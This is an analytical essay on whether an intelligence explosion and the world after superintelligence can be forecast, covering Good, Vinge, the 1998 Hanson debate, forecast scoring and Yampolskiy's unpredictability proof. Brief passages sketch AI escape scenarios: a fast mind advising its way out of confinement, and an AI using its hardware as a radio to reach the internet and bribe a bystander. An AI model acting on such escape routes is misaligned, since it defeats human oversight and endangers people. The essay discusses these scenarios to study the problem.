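# Whether an intelligence explosion and its outcomes can be forecast

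## What is to be forecast, and how forecasts are scored

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability, in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build a better one. Writers on the subject usually expect it to end in superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has yet seen such a process from start to finish, so every statement about when it will happen or what will result is a forecast. People have long disagreed about whether such forecasts can be worth anything.

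### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than its human builders could, and therefore one better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on until human intelligence lay far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations omit that condition.

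In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people, someone will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human, and the extended system will soon lead to superintelligence. Chalmers takes superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises hold only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Good's reasoning supports the third premise by assuming what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

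The argument for an explosion depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as capable as at the start. In a case that Chalmers offers to sceptics, a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving for ever, but their total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, so there is no explosion. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

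Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between people and machines. Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require it to be. The argument needs only a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. The link has to be assessed separately for each ability. Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, so even someone sure of an explosion in programming ability still has to ask what else would increase with it.

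In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) added that prediction fails once superhuman intelligence arrives, when people must discard their models of the future. He called this point the singularity and, in the same essay, gave a range of years for its arrival.

### Four targets

Good's reasoning does not fix a date for an intelligence explosion and does little to fix its pace. To include the word "soon" in the last step of the argument, Chalmers had to add the premise that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. He also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, think faster on them, and so finish the next design sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year,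 the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though physics would stop the series somewhere.

The pace of the loop Good described also depends on what the machines are improving. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs more chip production as well. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so these explosions could proceed at very different rates.

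A forecast can have any of four targets. The first is the date when the transition begins or when superintelligence first exists. The second is the speed of the transition, or how long it takes to get from systems about as capable as people to systems far beyond them. The third is the systems' choices, including the goals they pursue and the means they pick. The fourth is the state of the world afterwards, including whether humans survive and who holds power.

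A forecaster can know a good deal about one target and almost nothing about another. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of houses on hillsides. A structural engineer cannot predict the day a house will slide, but she can estimate how fast the risk rises with the steepness of the hill, foundation depth, soil type and storm severity. She also knows where the house will end up, even though she doesn't know when it will slide.

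Good likewise offered only a partial forecast. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to predict how those would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

People who confuse the forecasting targets end up with contradictory positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. The accelerating change school, in its boldest version, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The "event horizon" school, which he credits to Vinge, holds that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, to which he assigns Good and himself, expects progress to surge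 once smarter minds can build still smarter ones. Yudkowsky finds that the bold versions tend to contradict one another, as when someone extends today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. That seems right, but only for forecasts that go past the arrival. A forecaster can consistently use a trend to date the arrival and claim ignorance of everything after it, which is roughly what Vinge did.

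### What "predictable" can mean

In the strictest sense, something is predictable if people can be certain of it, as astronomers are of the date of an eclipse. A weaker sense allows a margin of error, such as a year give or take five, or a probability, such as 70 percent. In a still weaker sense, people can rank cases correctly, as the engineer ranks hillside houses, even if they can't give a trustworthy number. The weakest sense is doing better than a person who spreads probability equally over the possible answers.

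Forecasting researchers call this last person a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock used the chimp in his earlier studies of political experts, according to a review of long-range forecasts by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The chimp has a 50 percent chance of being right about whether a president will still be in office on some date, and a one in three chance of being right about whether a state's borders will expand, contract or stay the same.

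The chimp's random guesses can be very easy to beat. Most borders don't change, so someone who always predicts no change will be right more than one time in three without knowing anything about the country. A harder test is to beat a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, defines "skill" as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast. The choice of question matters as much as the choice of baseline. A fair test uses questions that are neither impossible nor obvious. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody should expect an expert to name the American president 25 years ahead, and that it was easy to see Pakistan and North Korea as greater proliferation risks than Ireland or Iceland.

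Even a baseline that gives every outcome equal odds is hard to define for the world after superintelligence, because there is no agreed list of outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "humans survive" and "humans die out", the baseline probability of extinction is one half. Splitting survival into five kinds of society lowers it to one in six.

Vinge's addition to Good can be stated as the claim that people cannot *usefully* forecast what follows the creation of superintelligence (the unpredictability claim). This raises a further difficulty, because a forecast's accuracy does not determine its usefulness. The WMO guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a forecast of high quality but little value. It also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast is poor by most standard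 measures, but a human forecaster may still find it very valuable. If the unpredictability claim means that nobody can say anything at all about what follows, one kind of forecast that reliably beats equal odds would refute it. If it means that no forecast will be good enough to act on, whether it is true depends on the decision being made.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast has to be clear enough for someone to tell later whether it came true. Open Philanthropy collected examples of forecasts that are clear enough and forecasts that aren't. In 1980, a forecaster expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear what would have counted. The forecaster should also attach a probability. Having half of one's predictions come true is a good record at 50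 percent confidence but a bad one at 90 percent.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. Calibration is valuable but easy to achieve, since anybody can do it by giving 50 percent to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

The coin-tosser lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. For a randomly chosen pair of events, one that happened and one that did not, the AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened, with a tie counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives an AUC of 1, and the coin-tosser gets 0.5.

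The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. In the WMO guide's invented year of rain forecasts, the forecaster said "rain" on 82 of the 105 days when it rained, a hit rate of 0.78, and on 38 of the 260 dry days, a false alarm rate of 0.15. With a probability forecast, one can set the threshold for saying "rain" anywhere, and the pairs of rates from different thresholds trace out the curve. For the yes-or-no forecasts in this example, the area under the curve is about 0.82.

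AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Someone who gave 2 percent to every event that happened and 1 percent to every event that didn't would have a perfect AUC but very poor calibration. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, found a milder case in a set of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

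Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score that now carries his name. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. (Brier's own version adds up the squares for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

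The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an event really has an 80 percent chance of happening, and compare three things a forecaster might say about it:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Underconfident and overconfident forecasts both score worse, on average, than the true probability. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to improve his score by giving only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

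A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Brier worked through ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew that rate in advance and said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts had a little less than half that error. Comparing the scores of people who answered different questions is riskier. Open Philanthropy notes that forecasters of sport or weather may score better than forecasters of rare disasters merely because their subject is easier.

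A single score is most misleading when events are rare. Suppose five of 100 countries will change their borders, and a forecaster gives each country a 5 percent chance. Her calibration is perfect, and her Brier score of 0.0475 looks much better than the 0.25 she would get by giving each country even odds. But her AUC is only 0.5, because her forecasts don't distinguish the five countries from the other 95.

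All these scores need many forecasts with known outcomes, but the arrival of superintelligence would be a single event. Someone who gave it a probability of 0.8 by a certain year and turned out wrong would score 0.64, but this would not show poor calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees such events fail to happen one time in five. Other evidence is therefore needed, and most kinds bear on only some of the four targets. Philosophical arguments concern what a less capable mind can know about a more capable one, so they bear on the systems' choices and the resulting world, but hardly at all on the date. Growth models derive a pace from an assumption about how strongly capability speeds its own improvement, but they don't include the systems' goals, so they can't predict what the systems would do. Past predictions of the date are evidence of how well people can predict it.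 Scored forecasts of technology and world politics show how accuracy holds up over years or decades, which matters for the date and, more loosely, for the state of the world afterwards, though humans made the decisions in all of those cases. Surveys can cover all four targets, but they record what people believe, and only the scores of the respondents' earlier answers can show how far to trust them. Extrapolated trends bear on the date and the early part of the speed as long as the forces behind the trend stay the same, but an intelligence explosion would change those forces, because machines would take over the research that people were doing while the trend formed.

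## Is the world after superintelligence unknowable?

Vinge came to the unpredictability claim through a problem he faced as a science fiction writer. Writers of "hard" science fiction set their stories in futures based on detailed reasoning about what technology could do. In his 1993 essay, Vinge recalls that such writers could once put their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Then their most careful extrapolations began to put greater-than-human minds only a short time ahead, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had perhaps always seemed to belong to a species that came after humans, but now even an empire of a few planets did.

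Novelists' difficulty in writing superhuman characters is only weak evidence that the world after superintelligence can't be forecast. A novel needs characters with motives and dialogue. A writer who can't invent these for a superhuman mind may still have good grounds to predict that its civilisation will use a lot of energy.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge supports the claim mainly by comparing humans with animals. Animals solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because they have to try out each solution in the world. People can run through "what if" cases in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines that run such cases even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He says he has only analogies for what will happen a month or two after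 the first superhuman machine appears, and the one he gives is the rise of humankind.

If this is an argument about pace, it shows at most that a lot would happen quickly. Fast events can still be predictable, as when engineers know where the rubble of a demolished building will land even though it falls in seconds. Vinge can conclude that the world after superintelligence is unknowable only if superhuman minds differ from human ones in kind, and he draws a distinction to argue that they do.

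Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-like mind that runs faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each day that passes for the masters gives the prisoner about 2,700 years to think, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that led to escape. "Strong superhumanity" is more than extra speed. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind run very fast, which probably still wouldn't arrive at a single human insight after living through a thousand years. He thinks most speculation about superintelligence pictures the weak sort, but that the best guesses about the world afterwards come from thinking about the strong sort.

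Vinge finds it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he suggests some features. Such minds could communicate at many rates, some much faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suspects that ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world, because people developed them for separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly.

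The argument has three steps. First, strong superhumans will be about as far above people as people are above dogs. Second, a mind cannot foresee what a mind that far above it will do. Third, the superhuman minds will run the world, so people cannot foresee what that world will be like. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a later formulation of the third step, in which humanity is no longer central and other intelligences drive events.

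Weak superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind that runs faster, makes forecasting harder than Vinge's emphasis on strong superhumanity suggests. Forecasters could easily understand a person who thought a million times faster, but they couldn't keep up. They would need 2,700 years to predict one day of that person's thinking by going through the same thoughts.

Vinge also makes several forecasts about the world after superintelligence. He expects attempts to confine superhuman machines to fail. He expects very high-bandwidth networks and niches for systems of about human ability, some of which might only process signals. He names human extinction as a possibility, and he thinks that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. Either that world is partly predictable or he had no grounds for these forecasts.

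### What the 1998 critics took the claim to be

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wanted Vinge's idea examined more closely. He invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, he reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits. Eight of the commenters appear again in a book chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

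Vinge noticed that these critics largely accepted that someone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, which in his experience people mostly doubted. They objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Several of them had in mind his remark that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, which is stronger than anything in the 1993 essay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" could mean at least three separate things: verticality (progress so fast that its curve looks vertical), the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. If the first two came about and the world afterwards turned out to be predictable, any argument over whether a singularity had taken place would only be about a word. Bostrom was not at all sure that unpredictability would follow from the other two, and he regretted that some people had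 made it part of the definition, because it tended to stop them thinking. Vinge replied that he regarded verticality as no more than a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

Anders Sandberg, another commenter, had sorted the meanings differently, and the writer Damien Broderick passed on his list. In the "transcension", people turn themselves into something altogether different through augmentation or by moving their minds into computers. At the "inflexion point", progress stops accelerating and begins to level off. The "wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which people today can't understand or predict much of what happens. Only the wall is a claim about knowledge. Broderick pointed out that our ignorance alone can make the wall look like the transcension, since a world can be unpredictable without having rewritten the laws of physics. Sandberg thought the transcension the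 most dangerous of the three ideas. In his experience, many discussions ended when somebody announced that nothing could be predicted, much as a believer might end one by invoking the will of God.

Vinge accepted that part of what he meant by "singularity" was a wall that nobody can see through. He took the metaphor from mathematics and general relativity, where a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". He did not mean that anything would become infinite. The failure of a simple model is a much weaker claim than a wall that nobody can see through, because people can look for a better model and sometimes find one.

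Bostrom also argued that if the world after superintelligence is unpredictable, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it, so nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, a conclusion few people would accept. He took the claim of unpredictability to mean that knowledge of that world is impossible, not just that people have little of it now. Vinge evidently thought people did have a reason to try. In 1993 he wrote that people are the initiators and are free to set the starting conditions, although, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which push is the right one.

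The objection shows that Vinge is inconsistent, but it doesn't refute the claim, because an unwelcome conclusion can be true. It is also slightly too strong, since someone who knew nothing about the world after superintelligence could still want to delay superintelligence for the sake of the years before it. But they could not prefer one design for a superintelligence to another because of where each would lead, and most work on steering the outcome depends on such preferences.

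### Whether people could understand such minds

Hanson criticized the claim that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand one much higher up. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstractly. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. People are already general in this sense. Understanding new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop those concepts or have them explained. For example, he noted that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious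 work. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared the gap between people and superhumans to the gap between an old processor and a new one with far more memory. He said a difference in kind would be more like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen nothing to suggest that superhumans would differ from us in that way. He admitted that if he was wrong, he might never know.

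These are good replies to the dog and goldfish analogies, but they support forecasting less well, because they only show what we could understand eventually. A slow computer with enough memory can run a fast computer's program, but it will finish long after the fast one, and an answer that arrives after the event isn't a forecast. The same problem applies to concepts that superhumans might one day explain to us. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who sided with Hanson in this exchange, said that understanding something doesn't necessarily make it predictable.

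One can also predict behaviour without understanding it. During the open discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) took up a version of Vinge's analogy in which superhumans are to people as people are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, but Finney argued that their instincts contain a rough model of the world, and that this model copes reasonably well with humans at the level of detail it covers. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some of the people who approach butterflies are trying to catch them. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living with people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it.

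The insect example should reassure forecasters only a little. A butterfly can dodge a hand, but it can't anticipate that a farmer will plough up the meadow, which matters much more to butterflies as a species. A simple model can likewise miss what is most important to predict. The butterfly's instincts also evolved over a very long history of encounters with large animals, in which butterflies that guessed wrong left fewer offspring, and people would have no such history with superintelligence.

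Sullivan's other example has the same weakness. In the discussion after the formal comments in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he suggested that large firms are already superhuman, since no single person is said to understand the whole of a Boeing 747. Yet passengers can predict quite confidently that the aircraft will land, because many others have landed and because the people at the firms that build them want roughly what the passengers want. We cannot safely assume that the first superintelligence will have a similar track record or want roughly what we want.

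### Forecasts from physics, economics and values

Without a historical record, a forecaster has to reason from principles that should still hold after superintelligence arrives. Nielsen and Bostrom each tried this.

Nielsen took "predictable" in roughly its weakest sense, that of improving on equal odds, so ruling out even a few futures counts as prediction. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which gives physicists good reason to think that neither is possible, even for a superintelligence. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Computer scientists have also proved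 that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem known as Succinct Circuit Value. Even modest cases would take an impossible amount of time and memory. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people might attain any goal that they could state and whose success they could measure objectively, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach.

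This refutes the claim that nothing can be known, but it gives people little to act on. Relativity would hold, and unknown quantum states would remain impossible to copy, whether people flourished or died out. Nielsen conceded that his limits were arguably not the interesting ones. He wasn't sure anybody could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which people struggle to forecast even in their own societies.

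Nielsen noted that Vinge was assuming superintelligent systems would take control of everything people care about controlling. The human future becomes unknowable only if they do, and Nielsen thought this far from certain. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the measure, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superintelligent systems wanted something people don't use, parts of human life might continue much as before and remain as predictable. Vinge found the bacteria comparison especially interesting and accepted that people and superintelligent systems might live side by side, but he warned that some "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind in human territory.

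Bostrom predicted from physics that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that we see no sign of alien civilisations because they have become too strange to interact with. But physics only limits how fast the sphere could grow. The forecast also depends on the superintelligence having a goal that more matter and energy would help it achieve, which is plausible for many goals but not all. Astronomers have seen no such sphere, so anyone who accepts the forecast must also suppose that other superintelligences are rare or very far away.

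Bostrom used economics to predict that several competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways expected of rational economic agents, though he suspected that there might be only one. Yudkowsky, who also contributed comments in 1998, doubted that such reasoning would still apply. People's expectations about society rest on facts such as limited resources and conflict between separate agents, and he questioned whether either would still exist. When asked what life after the singularity would be like, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

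Bostrom's third forecast, which he called the track hypothesis, is that history will run towards an end state set by the superintelligence's values, like a train on a track. He reasoned that humans will build the first superintelligence or turn into it, so they should be able to influence its values, and that advanced technology will let it make the world fit those values closely. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and work out which state of the world would satisfy each one as fully as possible. Bostrom saw that this might not yield much detail. Someone might know that the universe was going to contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to work out what physical arrangement that would require, or to imagine how it would feel to live there.

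The track hypothesis would give a short list of possible worlds, which is much more than Nielsen's limits provide. But it depends on the builders giving the system the values they intend. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, and the hypothesis offers no way to estimate how likely such a mistake is. The commenters also disagreed about what would happen if nobody made one. Bostrom held that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and that the idea of it rebelling in favour of a worthier goal was at most a projection of human psychology. Yudkowsky at that time expected superintelligent minds to work out for themselves what was truly good, and advised against giving them arbitrary goals at all. The track hypothesis depends on Bostrom being right that the builders' values would last.

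Their disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer. Earlier in 1998, a member of the list known as Dan C. had claimed that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that Dan probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people can. He wondered whether Dan meant only that he hadn't yet thought of a method he liked. Dan answered that for black holes he could look in the literature or ask an expert. Both had a point. The lack of experts on superintelligence is a fact about present knowledge and may change, but anyone who has to make a decision before then has to do without them.

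### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that, if it comes, it will bring kinds of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He called this the mild form of his claim and still found it very credible. Hanson held that any mind with human powers of abstraction could understand higher ones in general terms. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this view, only an intuition, which still inclined him to the strong form.

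Vinge also described a kind of superhuman that would be fairly easy to imagine. People are conscious of very little of what happens in their minds and rely on unconscious processes for many things, perhaps including creativity. A superhuman might be similar on a larger scale, with a huge inner organisation that sifts and combines information and, at the top, a conscious part no deeper than a person's. From outside, it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said this more level-headed picture had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

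Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied by this and shifted the dispute to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that we can hardly picture what our descendants will become if they survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years. He thought Vinge's view was radical because Vinge suggested that a comparable change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and he found too little argument for that speed.

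If he is right that the amount of change is what makes the future hard to predict, superintelligence would only make forecasters face that difficulty much sooner. How much anyone could say about the world five years after the first superintelligence would then depend on the speed of the transition, since a slow one would leave many present institutions in place and a fast one might leave few. Hanson had said in his original comments that he saw no sharp horizon, just a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". That is right only if the transition is slow enough. In a fast one, prediction could become so difficult within a year or two that the difference from a sharp horizon would hardly matter to people living through it.

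In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) wrote that his two statements left the form of the world after humans "not at all specified or restricted". He still ranked some scenarios by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very fast transition driven by large numbers of small connected computers at the top, and just below it a scenario in which no singularity happens because people never learn to manage very complex software. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

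People kept using strong language about unknowability after the exchange. In *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of a later talk, Brand reports that Vinge still expected a transformation beyond which the future is unknowable. Reason magazine quotes Vinge as saying that events beyond the transformation are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Broderick (2012) asked whether fiction and futurism might have no possible human histories left to model.

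Vinge may well be right that we can't imagine the world after superintelligence, but we can forecast facts about a world without being able to imagine it. In Bostrom's example of a universe filled with pleasure, nobody can imagine what living there would be like, yet somebody could correctly predict, on good grounds, that it would contain a great deal of pleasure. Unlike a flatworm, which can form no opinion about opera, a person can say several true things about a superintelligence, including that it won't send messages into the past.

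The mild claim, that the consequences of superintelligence will be less understandable than those of earlier inventions, is harder to dismiss. How pessimistic it should make a forecaster depends partly on how well people foresaw the consequences of those inventions. The claim bears most on what the systems will want and how they will treat humans, which is the question that matters most to the people making decisions now. On that question, the commenters had little besides Bostrom's argument from the builders' values and analogies to dogs, goldfish, butterflies and bacteria, with each animal leading to a different answer. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, complained during the discussion that a battle of analogies is "basically unresolvable", and that the real argument was about how a specific AI would work.

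## Can people predict an agent more capable than themselves?

The 1998 commenters argued about superintelligence by comparing it with dogs, goldfish and insects. Chess is a clearer case, because anyone can list a player's options and see who won. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than the people who programmed it. Those programmers couldn't have predicted all of its moves, because anyone who could would have been able to play the same moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did.

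*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Yet the more confident people are that a chess program is strong, the more confident they can be that it will win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which moves a more capable agent will make but fairly sure that it will reach its goal. Despite the name, the idea contradicts Vinge's strongest statements, since someone with this kind of uncertainty still knows something important about what will happen.

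### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky uses a chess example to separate forecasting an agent's moves from forecasting the outcome. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game, and a forecaster playing against it has no idea which is best, so he gives each 5 percent. His forecasts are certain to be well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will happen, but they don't distinguish the move Deep Blue will make from the other 19. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses each move by drawing at random from the forecaster's probabilities. He gives every move 5 percent for RandomBlue too, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

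A simplified position shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose one of the 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose, and Deep Blue can tell which is which but the forecaster can't. To the forecaster, each move has a 5 percent chance of being the winner, and therefore a 5 percent chance of being Deep Blue's choice. He can still be certain that Deep Blue will win, because he knows it will play the winning move, whichever that is. RandomBlue will win only one time in 20, or one time in 400 if it has to find such a move twice.

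This only works for someone who can't compute all the consequences of each move. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the winning move and assign it a probability of 100 percent. RandomBlue draws its moves from those probabilities, so it would play the winning move every time, and the two programs would play identically. Textbook probability theory usually assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what he knows. Nobody can do this in chess, so a person's beliefs about how the game will end can include information missing from his beliefs about the moves.

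Real forecasters are less ignorant than the one in the example. In an earlier version, Yudkowsky imagined a player that picked each move at random, using his own forecast of Kasparov's move as the probabilities. He said it would sometimes make terrible moves that Kasparov never would. Some readers objected that if he was sure Kasparov would never make a move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and then the random player wouldn't make it either. They were right, but a weak player is rarely that sure. If he gives blunders a total probability of 2 percent at each turn, the random player has only about a 45 percent chance of getting through 40 turns without one.

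The forecaster should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program made it. A move he thought unlikely probably has a strength he missed if Deep Blue made it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue did. He can't tell from the surprise alone which program he is facing, so he has to know that already. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system can surprise people while being less competent than they are, by searching among options that people have difficulty exploring. Most anecdotes about AI programs doing something unexpected can be read this way.

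### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that no person could accurately predict its decisions.

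The proof has to start from the assumption that a person can predict all of the superintelligence's decisions, because someone who could predict only some of them couldn't match its performance. The proof therefore shows at most that some decisions can't be predicted, and a person who predicted 999 out of every 1,000 would not contradict it. Some decisions are easy to predict however strong the player is, as when a chess player in check has only one legal move.

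Yampolskiy says that statistical predictions about an unpredictable system can still beat random guessing, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level of description even though nobody can predict them in full detail without letting them run. Anyone who cites the proof as evidence that nothing about a superintelligence is predictable is therefore going further than Yampolskiy did. The proof is still some reason for worry, since the one decision in 1,000 that people fail to foresee could be the one that matters.

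It is also doubtful that someone must be as smart as an agent to predict its decisions. A commenter on Arbital asked whether people could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its computations on paper. In principle they could, and they would match every move without being as intelligent as Deep Blue in any ordinary sense. But, like a slow computer running a fast one's program, they would get the answers too late to forecast the moves.

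A copy of the system removes the delay. Anyone who has the same chess program can give it the same position and see what it plays. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this, because it covers only prediction "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof has no such condition. A copy predicts well in chess because it needs only the same position, settings and thinking time. A copy of a system that acts in the world would also need the same inputs as the original, including other people's reactions, which nobody has in advance. If the system is dangerous, running an accurate copy may be dangerous too.

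In simple games with known best play, the argument fails altogether. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, in which even a superintelligence could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But the entry adds that this is true only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could use its circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, knowing the best play wouldn't help much.

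Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. This doesn't follow from the proof, because people can sometimes know that something is true of every action a program could take without knowing which one it will take. For example, a chess program that selects from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal move. Arbital applies the same idea to an AI that designs its own successor. The AI has to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will do, so its reasoning has to take the form "whatever the successor does, the following will be true".

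Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide for every program whether it will produce a specific output. Engineers can still choose a program whose behaviour they can check. It is much less clear that they could do this for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to list its possible actions.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professional commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Similarly, in 2003 the chess program Deep Junior sacrificed a bishop against Kasparov in New York, though people had once thought that a computer would never give up a piece without an immediate gain.

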